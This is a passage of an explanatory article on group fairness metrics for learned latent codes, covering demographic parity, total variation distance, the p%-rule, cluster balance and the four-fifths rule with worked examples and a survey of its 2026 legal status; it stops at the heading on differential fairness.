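# Group fairness metrics for learned latent representations: differential fairness, demographic parity, the p%-rule and subgroup fairness compared

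## What is a latent code, and why test it for fairness?

Group fairness metrics measure how differently a statistical model treats groups of people, such as women and men. Researchers devised most of them for decisions and predictions. For example, a metric might compare how often a lender's model approves applicants from each group, or how often it wrongly rejects them. But many machine-learning systems first condense each person's data into a summary, called a latent code, and then base decisions on it. The same kind of metric can be used to test the latent code.

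The learned function that produces the code is called an encoder. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) denotes it by f. The encoder turns a person's features x into a representation z = f(x), and later models use only z. A continuous code is a vector of numbers, often several hundred. A discrete code is one of K classes, so the encoder in effect sorts people into K bins. Some encoders are random and give each person a probability for every class, perhaps 86% for one and 14% for the other, instead of always assigning the same class.

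### A two-class example

"Latent" means hidden. A latent variable model assumes that each person has an unrecorded property that affects how likely the recorded facts about them are. Islam, Pan and Foulds (2024) built such a model on US census records in *Fair Inference for Discrete Latent Variable Models*. The model's latent code has two classes, which they intend to stand for "hard-working" and "not hard-working". The data doesn't record who works hard, so the model infers each person's class from facts such as work class, education, occupation and whether income reaches $50,000.

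The inference runs on Bayes' rule. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the two classes are equally common. In class 1, 60% of people have a high income and 50% have a degree; in class 2 the figures are 20% and 25%. Suppose also that within a class the two facts are independent, which is the assumption behind the name "naïve Bayes". For a person with a high income and a degree, the model multiplies:

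- class 1: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.150
- class 2: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.025

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.175, gives probabilities of about 86% and 14%. In a real model, a training algorithm learns the percentages from the recorded data, adjusting them until the model makes that data as probable as it can. Islam and colleagues simultaneously train a neural network, the encoder, to output the class probabilities directly from a person's data.

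Training of this kind finds two clusters of people, but nothing in the data determines which cluster to call "hard-working". Islam and colleagues assign the name through priors, which are starting assumptions about the model's parameters. For instance, a prior can tie the "hard-working" class to high income. The census extract does record weekly working hours, as shown on the *Adult* page of the University of California, Irvine (UCI), which hosts the data, but Islam and colleagues don't list hours among their inputs.

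### Groups and code rates

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, gender or age, across which someone wants to assess fairness. Leaving the attribute out of the encoder's input does not keep it out of the code, because other inputs are correlated with it. *LATTE* (2025) presents a method for turning bank clients' transactions into vectors, and its best vectors predicted a client's gender with an AUC of 0.90. Eight rival methods scored between 0.85 and 0.88. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A result like this shows that the information is available in the code, but not that any later model uses it. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) makes the same point.

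For a discrete code there is a more direct check, which is to count. Write q_k(s) for the code rate: the share of group s that the encoder assigns to class k. If the encoder gives probabilities, q_k(s) can be the average probability of class k over the people in the group. Here are invented rates for the two-class code:

| Code class | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1, "hard-working" | 0.40 | 0.50 |
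| k = 2, "not hard-working" | 0.60 | 0.50 |

So q_1(women) = 0.40 and q_1(men) = 0.50. Each column adds up to 1 because each person is assigned to one class. Parity means the rates in every row are equal across groups, and the metrics differ in how they measure departures from parity.

Women and men are single-attribute groups. An intersectional group consists of people who share the same value of every protected attribute. If race and gender are each recorded with two values, the four intersectional groups are white women, white men, non-white women and non-white men. Three two-valued attributes make eight groups. The rate for a single-attribute group is the average of the rates for the intersectional groups within it, weighted by size. If four fifths of the women in the table are white, with a rate of 0.42, and one fifth are non-white, with a rate of 0.32, the average is the 0.40 shown,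 and the table does not show the difference. Islam and colleagues draw their interest in these groups from intersectionality theory, a body of feminist and legal thought on how disadvantages such as racism and sexism combine.

### Why test the code and not only the decisions

One encoder may feed many decisions, including some that nobody has thought of yet. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder that the financial company Revolut trained on 26 million user records from 111 countries. It learned by filling in masked pieces of customers' histories rather than by training for a particular task. Its vectors were then used for credit scoring, fraud detection, estimating customers' lifetime value, product recommendation and other tasks, and a simple linear model on top of them was often enough. *EventGPT* (Burakov, 2026) takes the same approach with public data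 on bank clients. One stored vector per customer and date is used for ten prediction tasks, and a new task needs only a small model fitted to the stored vectors.

Pouget and colleagues imagine a company whose leadership wants to share customer data with its engineering, sales and marketing teams. If each team trains on the raw data, the leadership has to check every model for discrimination, which can become prohibitively complex and expensive. The leadership could instead have one trusted team turn the data into a code without indicators of group membership, and give the other teams only that code. It would then only need to check the code. Islam, Pan and Foulds (2022), in the first version of their paper, call such a code a "parity bottleneck".

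Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, describe a similar case in which a data owner sells to a prediction vendor. They distinguish an indifferent vendor, who wants accurate predictions and does not care whether they are fair, from an adversarial one, who is trying to discriminate. Asking an adversarial vendor to behave well will not stop it from discriminating, but selling it a code with the same distribution in every group would, provided the vendor has no other data about the same people.

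The other reason to test a code is that its classes can be labelled with judgments about people. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that nobody can observe socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness or the risk that a defendant will reoffend. People infer these from what they can observe, using assumptions that may suit some groups worse than others. One of their examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use. It combines a defendant's criminal history, associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency into a risk score from one to ten. A judge can act on this score directly, without another model.

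Besides diligence, Islam and colleagues infer a three-class code for a defendant's risk of crime (low, medium or high) and another that may represent a patient's length of stay in hospital (short, medium or long). If an encoder labels women "not hard-working" more often than men, women have grounds to object regardless of how the label is used. Islam and colleagues also consider the harder case in which the data support the inference. Police stop members of racial minorities more often than white people, so a model of traffic records might infer that minorities drive more aggressively. That inference could fit the records and still be false because of how the records were produced, or it could do harm when someone acts on it.

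### What changes between a prediction and a code

Much of the fairness literature assumes that a prediction can be compared with a true outcome. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines equalized odds, which requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true outcome. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means that all groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. For example, in each group, about 30% of the people with a risk score of 30% should go on to have the outcome. Nobody can compute either criterion for "hard-working", because both need true outcomes, or labels, and it has none.

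Sometimes a recorded outcome can stand in for what a latent code is meant to represent. The COMPAS data record whether a defendant was back in jail on a new charge within two years, and one could compute equalized odds for the risk-of-crime code against that record. The result would apply to the recorded outcome, not to crime itself. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) stress in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that these labels capture re-arrest rather than re-offending, so they depend on where and how the police work. *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026) argues more generally that a metric based on recorded outcomes will pass a model that perfectly reproduces historical bias, while demographic parity does not use the labels at all. Whether that is a strength depends on how far one trusts the labels. Madras and colleagues note that demographic parity becomes less useful when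 the groups differ in their base rates, meaning the share of each group that really has the outcome.

Codes also have no obvious favourable outcome. With a loan, the favourable outcome is approval, so a metric can compare approval rates alone. A short expected hospital stay may be good news for a patient, but if the hospital allocates staff and beds by expected stay, patients in the "long" class get more resources. Many clusters don't even have an agreed name. The person computing the metric therefore has to look at all the classes.

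With more than two classes, the result can depend on which class is checked. Suppose an encoder assigns 50% of one group to "short", 30% to "medium" and 20% to "long", but assigns 20%, 30% and 50% of another group to those classes. Someone who checked only the medium class would find perfect parity. Islam and colleagues address this with worst-class reporting. They compute the metric for each class separately and report the least fair value.

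A continuous code z has no classes to count. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* states the corresponding requirement, that the whole distribution of z be identical across groups. Checking this requires methods other than counting.

### The datasets

Three public datasets supply the codes on which Islam and colleagues computed all four metrics.

The Adult dataset covers 48,842 people from the 1994 US census database, and the task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, according to UCI. Fabris and colleagues found that fairness researchers use Adult more than any other dataset. They call its prediction task contrived because predicting income from census answers has little social use and fairness results are very sensitive to the arbitrary $50,000 threshold. Islam and colleagues use race, gender and nationality (US or non-US) as the protected attributes.

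The COMPAS dataset, compiled for an outside audit of racial bias in the COMPAS tool, describes defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the tool scored in 2013 and 2014. Fabris and colleagues report clerical errors, mismatches between the dataset's sources, and the problem with re-arrest. Islam and colleagues use a version with about 6,900 people and treat race and gender as protected attributes.

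The Heritage Health Prize data come from a $3 million competition that a Californian health organisation launched in 2011 to predict how many days patients would spend in hospital the following year. El Emam, Arbuckle and colleagues (2012), in *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data*, describe three years of insurance claims for 113,000 patients. Islam and colleagues, who use age and gender as protected attributes, report about 170,000 individuals. Counting some patients once for each of several years could account for the difference, but Islam and colleagues do not explain it.

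### The four metrics

Four metrics remain usable on a discrete code without labels, because all they require for each person is a code class and a group.

- Demographic parity (δ-DP) looks at the largest difference in code rate between groups of one attribute, such as women and men.
- The p%-rule divides the lower rate by the higher one and reports the smallest such ratio as a percentage, so that 100 is parity.
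- Differential fairness (ε-DF) also works with ratios, on a logarithmic scale, and takes the largest gap between any two intersectional groups.
- Subgroup fairness (γ-SF) compares each group's rate with the rate in the whole population, and multiplies the difference by the group's share of that population.

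## What does demographic parity measure on a code?

For a yes-or-no decision, demographic parity requires every group to receive the favourable answer at the same rate. If Ŷ = 1 is the favourable answer and A is the protected attribute, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) must be the same for every value a. A bank that approves 30% of women and 30% of men satisfies parity, whichever women and men it approves. If it approves 30% of women and 42% of men, the demographic parity gap is 0.12.

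*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists statistical parity, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking, group fairness and independence as other names for demographic parity. "Independence" is the most helpful name when testing a code, because it does not imply that one answer is favourable. It means that the decision Ŷ is statistically independent of the group A, so knowing the decision about a person gives you no information about their group.

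Demographic parity on a code Z requires Z, rather than Ŷ, to be independent of A. For a discrete code, this means that q_k(s) = q_k(s′) for every class k and every pair of groups s and s′. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* proves that any later decision that uses only a code meeting this condition also satisfies parity.

Real encoders rarely achieve exact equality, so a metric has to say how far off they are. The one that Islam and colleagues report is the worst-class gap:

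δ = max over k, s, s′ of |q_k(s) − q_k(s′)|

In the invented "hard-working" example, the code rates for women and men differ by 0.10 in both classes, so δ = 0.10. In the hospital example, the gaps for short, medium and long stays are 0.30, 0 and 0.30, so δ = 0.30.

The maximum over s and s′ handles attributes with more than two values. Suppose three racial groups have rates of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.35 in some class. The pairwise gaps are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.15, and only the largest counts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, use the same rule for decisions, following the Fairlearn software toolkit. Dividing a group more finely can raise δ but never lower it, because the undivided group's rate is an average of the rates of its parts. A gap over five racial categories is therefore not comparable with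 a gap over two. Islam and colleagues also compute δ separately for each protected attribute, so a model of the Adult data gets three values.

### From advertising categories to prototypes

The idea of applying parity to codes is about as old as the field. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) discusses an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 categories. One category, "White Picket Fences", covered people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000. Capital One used a visitor's category to decide which credit card to show. In the terms used here, the network was an encoder with K = 66 and Capital One's rule was a downstream classifier. The paper defines statistical parity for any such assignment of people to categories.

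Two years later, three of the same researchers helped to build an encoder that learns to satisfy parity. According to *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (2023), this work started the study of fair representation learning. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, represent each code class by a prototype, which is an imaginary person with a value for every feature. The encoder measures the distance d(x, v_k) from a real person x to each prototype v_k and converts the distances into probabilities:

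P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

With two prototypes, someone at distance 1 from the first and 2 from the second gets probabilities of about 73% and 27%. Training then moves the prototypes to minimize a weighted sum of three losses.

- L_z is the parity loss. For each prototype, take the average probability in the protected group and the average probability among everyone else. L_z adds up the absolute differences between these averages over all the prototypes.
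- L_x is the reconstruction loss. The model tries to rebuild each person's features from the code, as an average of the prototypes weighted by that person's probabilities, and L_x adds up the squared errors.
- L_y is the prediction loss. Each prototype carries a number between 0 and 1, and the weighted average of these numbers is the model's prediction of a recorded outcome, such as high income. L_y grows as the predictions get worse.

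The parity loss alone would be useless, since an encoder can make it zero by giving everybody the same probabilities. The other two losses penalise that solution because such a code contains no information about anyone. Zemel and colleagues set the weight on L_x to 0.01 and tried weights between 0.1 and 10 on the others. They also tried a version without the parity loss.

On the Adult data, with gender as the protected attribute, the largest gap for any prototype was 0.0027 among people not used in training. To test the code on a new task, Zemel and colleagues removed age from the inputs, learned the code again, and trained a linear model to predict age from it. This model's accuracy was less than 7% lower than that of a linear model that used the original features, and the gap between women and men in its predictions was more than 97% smaller.

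### Total variation distance

The loss that Zemel and colleagues minimised is not quite the quantity they reported. L_z adds up the gaps over all prototypes, whereas 0.0027 is only the largest of them. Half of the sum is the total variation distance:

TV(s, s′) = ½ Σ_k |q_k(s) − q_k(s′)|

The total variation distance between two groups ranges from 0, when they have the same rate in every class, to 1, when they have no class in common. Dwork and colleagues use it to define approximate parity, where an assignment satisfies parity "up to bias ε" if the distance is at most ε.

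With two classes, total variation distance and the worst-class gap are always equal. Any rate that is 0.10 higher in one class must be 0.10 lower in the other, and half of 0.10 + 0.10 is 0.10. With four classes they can come apart. Here are two invented encoders that treat men identically:

| Code class | Men, both encoders | Women, encoder A | Women, encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
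| 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The worst-class gap is 0.10 for both encoders, but the total variation distance is 0.10 for encoder A and 0.20 for encoder B. This difference matters when someone makes the same decision for several classes. If a lender approves everyone in classes 1 and 2, it approves 70% of women and 50% of men under encoder B. Under encoder A, no choice of classes produces a gap above 0.10. Total variation distance is the largest gap that combining classes can produce, so it is a better guide to later decisions than the worst-class gap.

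δ and the total variation distance can differ greatly when there are many classes. Since the sum has K terms and none exceeds δ, the total variation distance can reach Kδ/2. If the advertising network had spread one group evenly over 33 of its categories and another group evenly over the other 33, every gap would be 1/33, so δ would be about 0.03, which looks like near-parity. Yet the total variation distance would be 1, and a visitor's category would always reveal the visitor's group. For the same reason, a δ of 0.0027 is hard to interpret without the number of prototypes. The total variation distance could be as high as 0.0135 with ten prototypes and 0.135 with a hundred.

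### Differences that parity leaves out

Both quantities measure differences in percentage points, which are usually what people care about for common classes but are less informative for rare ones. Suppose an encoder labels 2% of one group and 1% of another "high risk". The gap is 0.01, the same as for rates of 51% and 50%, but at the lower rates members of one group are twice as likely to get the label. Ratio-based metrics such as the p%-rule distinguish these cases.

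Because δ-DP takes one attribute at a time, it can also be zero for race and zero for gender while intersectional groups fare very differently. Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi (2023), in *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning*, imagine a police raid with 100 suspects: 20 white men, 20 white women, 40 black men and 20 black women. A model sorts them into "drug trafficker" and "innocent". Suppose it assigns these numbers to the trafficker class:

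| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 40 |
| Black | 10 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 30 of 60 |
| Both | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50 of 100 |

The rate is 50% for men, women, white people and black people, so both values of δ are zero. But the model accuses every black woman and no white woman. The total variation distance for each attribute would also be zero.

### Can parity hold while people are treated badly?

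Demographic parity compares group averages, so it doesn't measure which members of a group are assigned to which class. Suppose an encoder assigns men to "hard-working" based on their work records, but assigns women by tossing a coin weighted to match the men's rate. Its parity gap is zero, apart from chance variation. *Machine learning fairness notions* warns that parity is particularly easy to game in this way.

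Dwork and colleagues made this objection before anyone had trained an encoder for parity. They grant that parity stops a classifier from picking out a group through features that stand in for membership. But they argue that it is inadequate as a definition of fairness, because it can hold while individuals get a "blatantly unfair" result. In one of their examples, an employer interviews the required share of minority candidates but deliberately picks unqualified ones, so that their failure can justify discrimination later. The unfairness can also be unintentional. If the most talented students in one group go into engineering and those in the other go into finance, an employer who looks for talent only among people with a finance background may hire from both groups at equal rates and still overlook the best people in the first.

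In another of their cases, the HIV-positive people in a code class B are exactly those who have AIDS. B contains the same proportion of HIV-negative people as of HIV-positive people, so it satisfies parity for HIV status. A company can still turn away everyone in B, including every person who has AIDS.

Dwork and colleagues propose requiring that similar people get similar treatment. If d(x, y) measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task, the probabilities the encoder gives them may differ by at most d(x, y). This would rule out the coin-tossing encoder, which always labels a man with a good work record "hard-working" but gives a woman with a nearly identical record only the coin's chance of that label. However, somebody has to supply d, which Dwork and colleagues call one of the most challenging parts of their framework. This looks especially hard for the "hard-working"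 code, since d would have to measure how much two people differ in diligence, which the model is trying to infer.

Zemel and colleagues try to avoid this problem by learning the distance from data. They also check how closely each person's prediction matches those for the people with the most similar features. On all three of their datasets, their model was more consistent in this sense than the methods they compared it with. A low parity gap does not imply a good result on this check.

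### The case for parity when the data reflect injustice

Defenders of parity reply that similarity between records is a poor guide when the records are the product of injustice. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as intelligence, from the features used to measure them, such as an IQ score. On the view they call "what you see is what you get", the features are accurate, so it makes sense to treat people with similar features similarly. On the view they call "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in the underlying quality, so any difference in the features must come from how people were measured. Treating similar records similarly would then carry that distortion into the decision, while equal rates across groups would remove it.

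Unequal records can also be accurate and still reflect injustice. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, discuss an example from the philosopher Reuben Binns in which records show that women have repaid loans less often than men. Lenders may have let men pay late but not women, in which case the records mislead. Or more women may be single parents and really find it harder to repay. Either explanation might give a lender reason to equalise approval rates, if the cause is unjust. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) adds that this must not harm the disadvantaged group, as a loan may if the borrower can't repay it.

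Dwork and colleagues come close to this position. They discuss affirmative action as a case for adjusting d so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other group, even if their records differ. The reply still does not justify the coin-tossing encoder, because it shows at most that the rates should be equal and leaves open whether the right women are in the class.

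Equal rates are not always the right response to injustice either. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a severe congenital disorder that is more common in one group because poverty and discrimination force its members to live near polluting factories. A perfectly accurate test identifies the affected pregnancies, and a therapy prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines. Equalising treatment rates would mean withholding the therapy from someone who needs it or giving it to someone who doesn't, and no one would gain. They also give a case for parity where there is no injustice, in which rescue drones save the most lives by flying to a crowded city and so largely abandon a group that happens to live in the suburbs.

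The case for a low δ depends on what the code is for. It is fairly strong for "hard-working", which Islam and colleagues infer partly from income and occupation, because unequal opportunities affect both. It is weaker for their length-of-stay code when the protected attribute is age. If older patients need longer stays, a hospital that used a code with equal rates for every age group would misallocate beds and staff.

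## What does the p%-rule measure, and where does 80% come from?

The p%-rule compares two groups' rates by dividing one by the other, whereas demographic parity subtracts them. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, define it for a yes-or-no decision Ŷ and a protected attribute A with two values:

min( P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0), P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) ) ≥ p/100

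The second fraction is the reciprocal of the first, so taking the minimum gives the same result whichever group is in the numerator. A bank that approves 30% of women and 42% of men has a ratio of 30/42, or about 71%, which satisfies a 70%-rule but not an 80%-rule. Islam and colleagues report the ratio itself as the p%-rule value rather than fixing p in advance.

Because the p%-rule divides one group's rate by the other's, the same gap between rates lowers its value more when the outcome is rare. Rates of 2% and 1% give a value of 50, while rates of 51% and 50% give 98.

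When an attribute has more than two values, the result depends on the comparison group. As Zafar and colleagues word it, the rule compares people who have a given value with everyone who doesn't. Take three racial groups of equal size with rates of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.35. The lowest group's rate is 74% of the average for the other two, but only 70% of the highest group's rate. Comparing every pair of groups is stricter because averaging the other groups hides the extremes.

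The ratio is also hard to train on because it changes only when someone's decision switches between yes and no, so a small adjustment to the model often has no effect on it. Zafar and colleagues constrain the covariance between the protected attribute and each person's distance from the decision boundary. Tightening this constraint tends to raise the ratio, but a covariance of zero doesn't guarantee a ratio of 100%. The ratio is easier to train on when an encoder outputs class probabilities, because the code rates then change smoothly with the encoder.

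### The rule applied to a code

For a discrete code, Islam and colleagues compute the ratio in every class and report the worst one:

p%-rule value = 100 × min over k, s, s′ of q_k(s) / q_k(s′)

In the invented "hard-working" example, the ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 80% in the first class and 0.50/0.60 = 83% in the second, so the value is 80. In the hospital example, the ratios for short, medium and long stays are 40%, 100% and 40%, so the value is 40.

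Checking every class matters more for the p%-rule than for demographic parity, because a ratio depends on which outcome you count. Suppose a company hires 31% of one group and 93% of another. The ratio of hiring rates is 33%. The company rejects 69% of the first group and 7% of the second, so the ratio of rejection rates is about 10%. The demographic parity gap is 62 percentage points for both outcomes.

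For hiring, most people would treat being hired as the favourable outcome and report 33%. A latent code has no class marked as favourable, so reporting the worst class gives 10%.

With two classes and two groups, the rarer class always determines the p%-rule value because it has the smaller ratio. Let a and b be the groups' rates in class 1, with a < b. The ratio is a/b in class 1 and (1 − b)/(1 − a) in class 2. Cross-multiplying shows that the class 1 ratio is smaller when a(1 − a) < b(1 − b), or equivalently (b − a)(1 − a − b) > 0. Since b − a is positive, this holds exactly when a + b < 1, meaning that the average of the two rates is below one half.

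There is no such strict result for three or more classes, but rare classes still tend to determine the value, because a gap of one percentage point is a large fraction of a small rate. If a class that contains 1% of people includes nobody from one of the groups, the value for the whole code is 0, however closely the groups match in every other class.

### The mix of groups inside a cluster

Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, use a different ratio, called balance, for clusters. They count the members of two groups inside each cluster, divide the smaller count by the larger, and take the lowest result across all clusters. A cluster of 40 women and 40 men has a balance of 1, and a cluster containing only men has a balance of 0.

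They describe their notion of fairness as closely related to the p%-rule, and the link is easy to write down. If there are N_w women and N_m men, then in cluster k:

women / men = (N_w / N_m) × q_k(women) / q_k(men)

When there are as many women as men, the first factor is 1, and balance equals the p%-rule value divided by 100. When the groups differ in size, the maximum balance is below 1. With 200 women and 800 men, it is 0.25, which a clustering reaches only at parity, when every cluster contains one woman for every four men.

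Below the ceiling, the two metrics can disagree badly. Here is an invented code for those 1,000 people:

| Code class | Women | Men | Balance | Ratio of code rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High risk" | 40 (20%) | 40 (5%) | 1.00 | 25% |
| "Low risk" | 160 (80%) | 760 (95%) | 0.21 | 84% |

The balance of the whole clustering is 0.21, not far below the ceiling, and the "high risk" cluster has perfect balance because it is half women and half men. But women are four times as likely as men to be in that cluster, so the p%-rule value is 25. Balance is useful when the mix within a cluster matters in itself, as it might for school classes, but it is a poor check on a code whose clusters represent judgments about people.

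Chierichetti and colleagues' clustering method can avoid this problem. It first splits people into "fairlets", small sets that preserve the population's balance. In this example, each fairlet would contain one woman and four men. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the fairlets instead of the individuals, so every cluster has the same mix. As a result, some people end up in a cluster whose centre is not the nearest to them. If the target is the highest possible balance, the resulting code has a p%-rule value of 100. With a lower target, a code like the one in the table could pass.

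### The four-fifths rule

The figure of 80% comes from American employment law. In 1978, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (EEOC, 1978). Under section 1607.4(D), the agencies generally regard it as evidence of "adverse impact" if the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths (80%) of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

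The agencies worked through an example in *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979):

| Group | Hiring rate | Ratio to the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | – |
| Black | 51% | 85% |
| Hispanic | 48% | 80% |
| American Indian | 45% | 75% |

On these figures alone, the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians. The agencies call it a "rule of thumb" that is "not intended as a legal definition". They adopted it as a practical way to focus on serious discrepancies.

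A low ratio therefore starts an inquiry, in which the employer can still justify the procedure, usually with evidence that it predicts or reflects job performance. The guidelines also allow exceptions both above and below 80%. A ratio below 80% may not count if the numbers are too small for the difference to be statistically significant. If a firm hires three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, but hiring one more woman would bring it to 100%. A special recruiting drive can also make the ratio misleading by bringing in applicants who are not typical of their group.

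A ratio above 80% may still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. It may also count if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying, since people who never apply don't appear in the selection rate.

### How machine learning researchers use the rule

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that computer scientists have mistaken this rule of thumb for the law itself. "Disparate impact" refers to a body of discrimination law and to a court's or regulator's finding that someone has broken it. Watkins and colleagues trace a third use to a 2015 computer science paper, which defined a dataset as having disparate impact if one group's rate of positive outcomes is at most 80% of another's.

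A legal finding requires much more than calculating one ratio. Someone first has to choose a comparison population, and courts have rejected cases over this choice. For example, if the question is whether New York discriminates against women when hiring firefighters for Brooklyn, the comparison could be with the women of Brooklyn or of the whole city. The next choice is a statistical test. Watkins and colleagues say that courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding. The employer can then argue that the practice serves a business need, and the parties may dispute whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

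The 2015 definition also changed which rates are compared. It divides the minority's rate by the majority's, while the guidelines compare each group's rate with the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 60% of minority applicants and 30% of majority applicants, the 2015 ratio is 2, which raises no concern. Under the guidelines, the majority's rate is half of the highest rate, which is below the 80% threshold.

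This second objection doesn't apply to the p%-rule, since Zafar and colleagues take the smaller of the two fractions. Watkins and colleagues recommend the same symmetric form for two groups. For more than two, they recommend dividing each group's rate by the highest rate and taking the lowest ratio.

The first objection does apply. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination law sets no numerical formula, yet they also write that satisfying a p%-rule enables compliance with the disparate impact doctrine "in its basic form". They do try to represent the business-need defence. In one version of their method, the user sets how much accuracy the model may lose, and training then minimises the covariance within that limit. This accounts for the accuracy lost to fairness, but an employer might also have to show that the outcome the model predicts is relevant to the job, which the method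 does not address.

Software has spread the 80% threshold further. Watkins and colleagues reviewed seven fairness toolkits and found that six suggested it. Microsoft's Fairlearn was the exception, but they also found a data scientist who had looked for a threshold there without success and taken 80% from IBM's toolkit instead. Aequitas applies a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other metrics too, such as the ratio of false positive rates. Audit-AI's documentation calls 80% "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC".

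Another reason not to treat 80 as a pass mark for a latent code is that the guidelines cover employment decisions, and none of the codes that Islam and colleagues study selects people for a job. If an employer used a code in hiring, Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, might apply to the resulting decisions. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how the law may apply to selection tools that use AI. The relevant rates would then be the employer's selection rates, which could differ from the code rates.

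Worst-class reporting also makes the threshold stricter than the agencies intended. In their 1979 example, the rejection rates are 40% for white, 52% for Hispanic and 55% for American Indian applicants. Dividing the white rate by each of the others gives 77% and 73%, so counting both outcomes would flag two groups, where the agencies flagged one. The hiring and rejection ratios differ more when most people are hired. Hiring rates of 93% and 88% have a ratio of 95%, but the corresponding rejection rates of 7% and 12% have a ratio of 58%.

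### The rule's legal status

The US government began to withdraw the guidelines in 2026. On 9 June, at the request of the EEOC's chair, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they provide for holding employers liable for unequal effects, regardless of likely intent. In the office's view, this pressures employers to make race-based decisions to avoid being sued. The opinion criticises the guidelines' demands for evidence that a selection procedure is valid but never mentions the four-fifths rule.

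The Office of Legal Counsel narrows disparate-impact liability without abolishing it. It treats unequal outcomes as a sign that an employer probably discriminated on purpose. The employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, while the plaintiff has to show that this specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one. In announcing the opinion, the Justice Department said that businesses could use aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores without fear of breaking the law simply because results differ between groups.

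The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for hiring at federal agencies, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. The employment-law firm NT Lakis reports that the change took effect on 31 July and that agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

The EEOC's own version applies to private employers, and two plans would affect it. According to *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* in the National Law Review (2026), one would rescind the interpretive guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The agenda's dates are only targets. The other plan would rescind the duty to keep records, and it still had to go through public comment. Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the EEOC has also sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. The four-fifths rule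 stays in the EEOC's regulations until a final rule removing it takes effect, and anyone relying on it can check its status in the Federal Register.

If the EEOC rescinded the guidelines, that would not remove other agencies' copies. The Labor Department's copy, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, was still in force on 16 June 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. However, part of its authority comes from Executive Order 11246, which the government has revoked.

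None of this changes Title VII itself. Congress wrote a three-step test for disparate impact into the statute in 1991. The person suing first shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact. The statute sets no ratio for any of these steps.

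*Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* in the Daily Report (2026) notes that private plaintiffs can still sue on this basis and that statistics will remain central to their cases. It adds that several states, including California and New Jersey, have enacted or proposed requirements that employers check AI systems for discriminatory outcomes.

### Intersectional groups

In 1979, the agencies also decided that employers did not have to compare white men, white women, black men and black women. They reasoned that a neutral and objective procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup, but added that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup might suggest discrimination.

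This reasoning doesn't follow from arithmetic alone. In the police raid example, the p%-rule value is 100 for both race and gender, yet the model accuses every black woman and no white woman. Islam and colleagues compute the p%-rule one attribute at a time, so they can miss such a case too.

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires audits of automated hiring tools, covers intersectional groups. Under the city's 2023 rules, an auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group rate, for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. The city did not set a minimum ratio that a tool must meet.

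## What does differential fairness measure?

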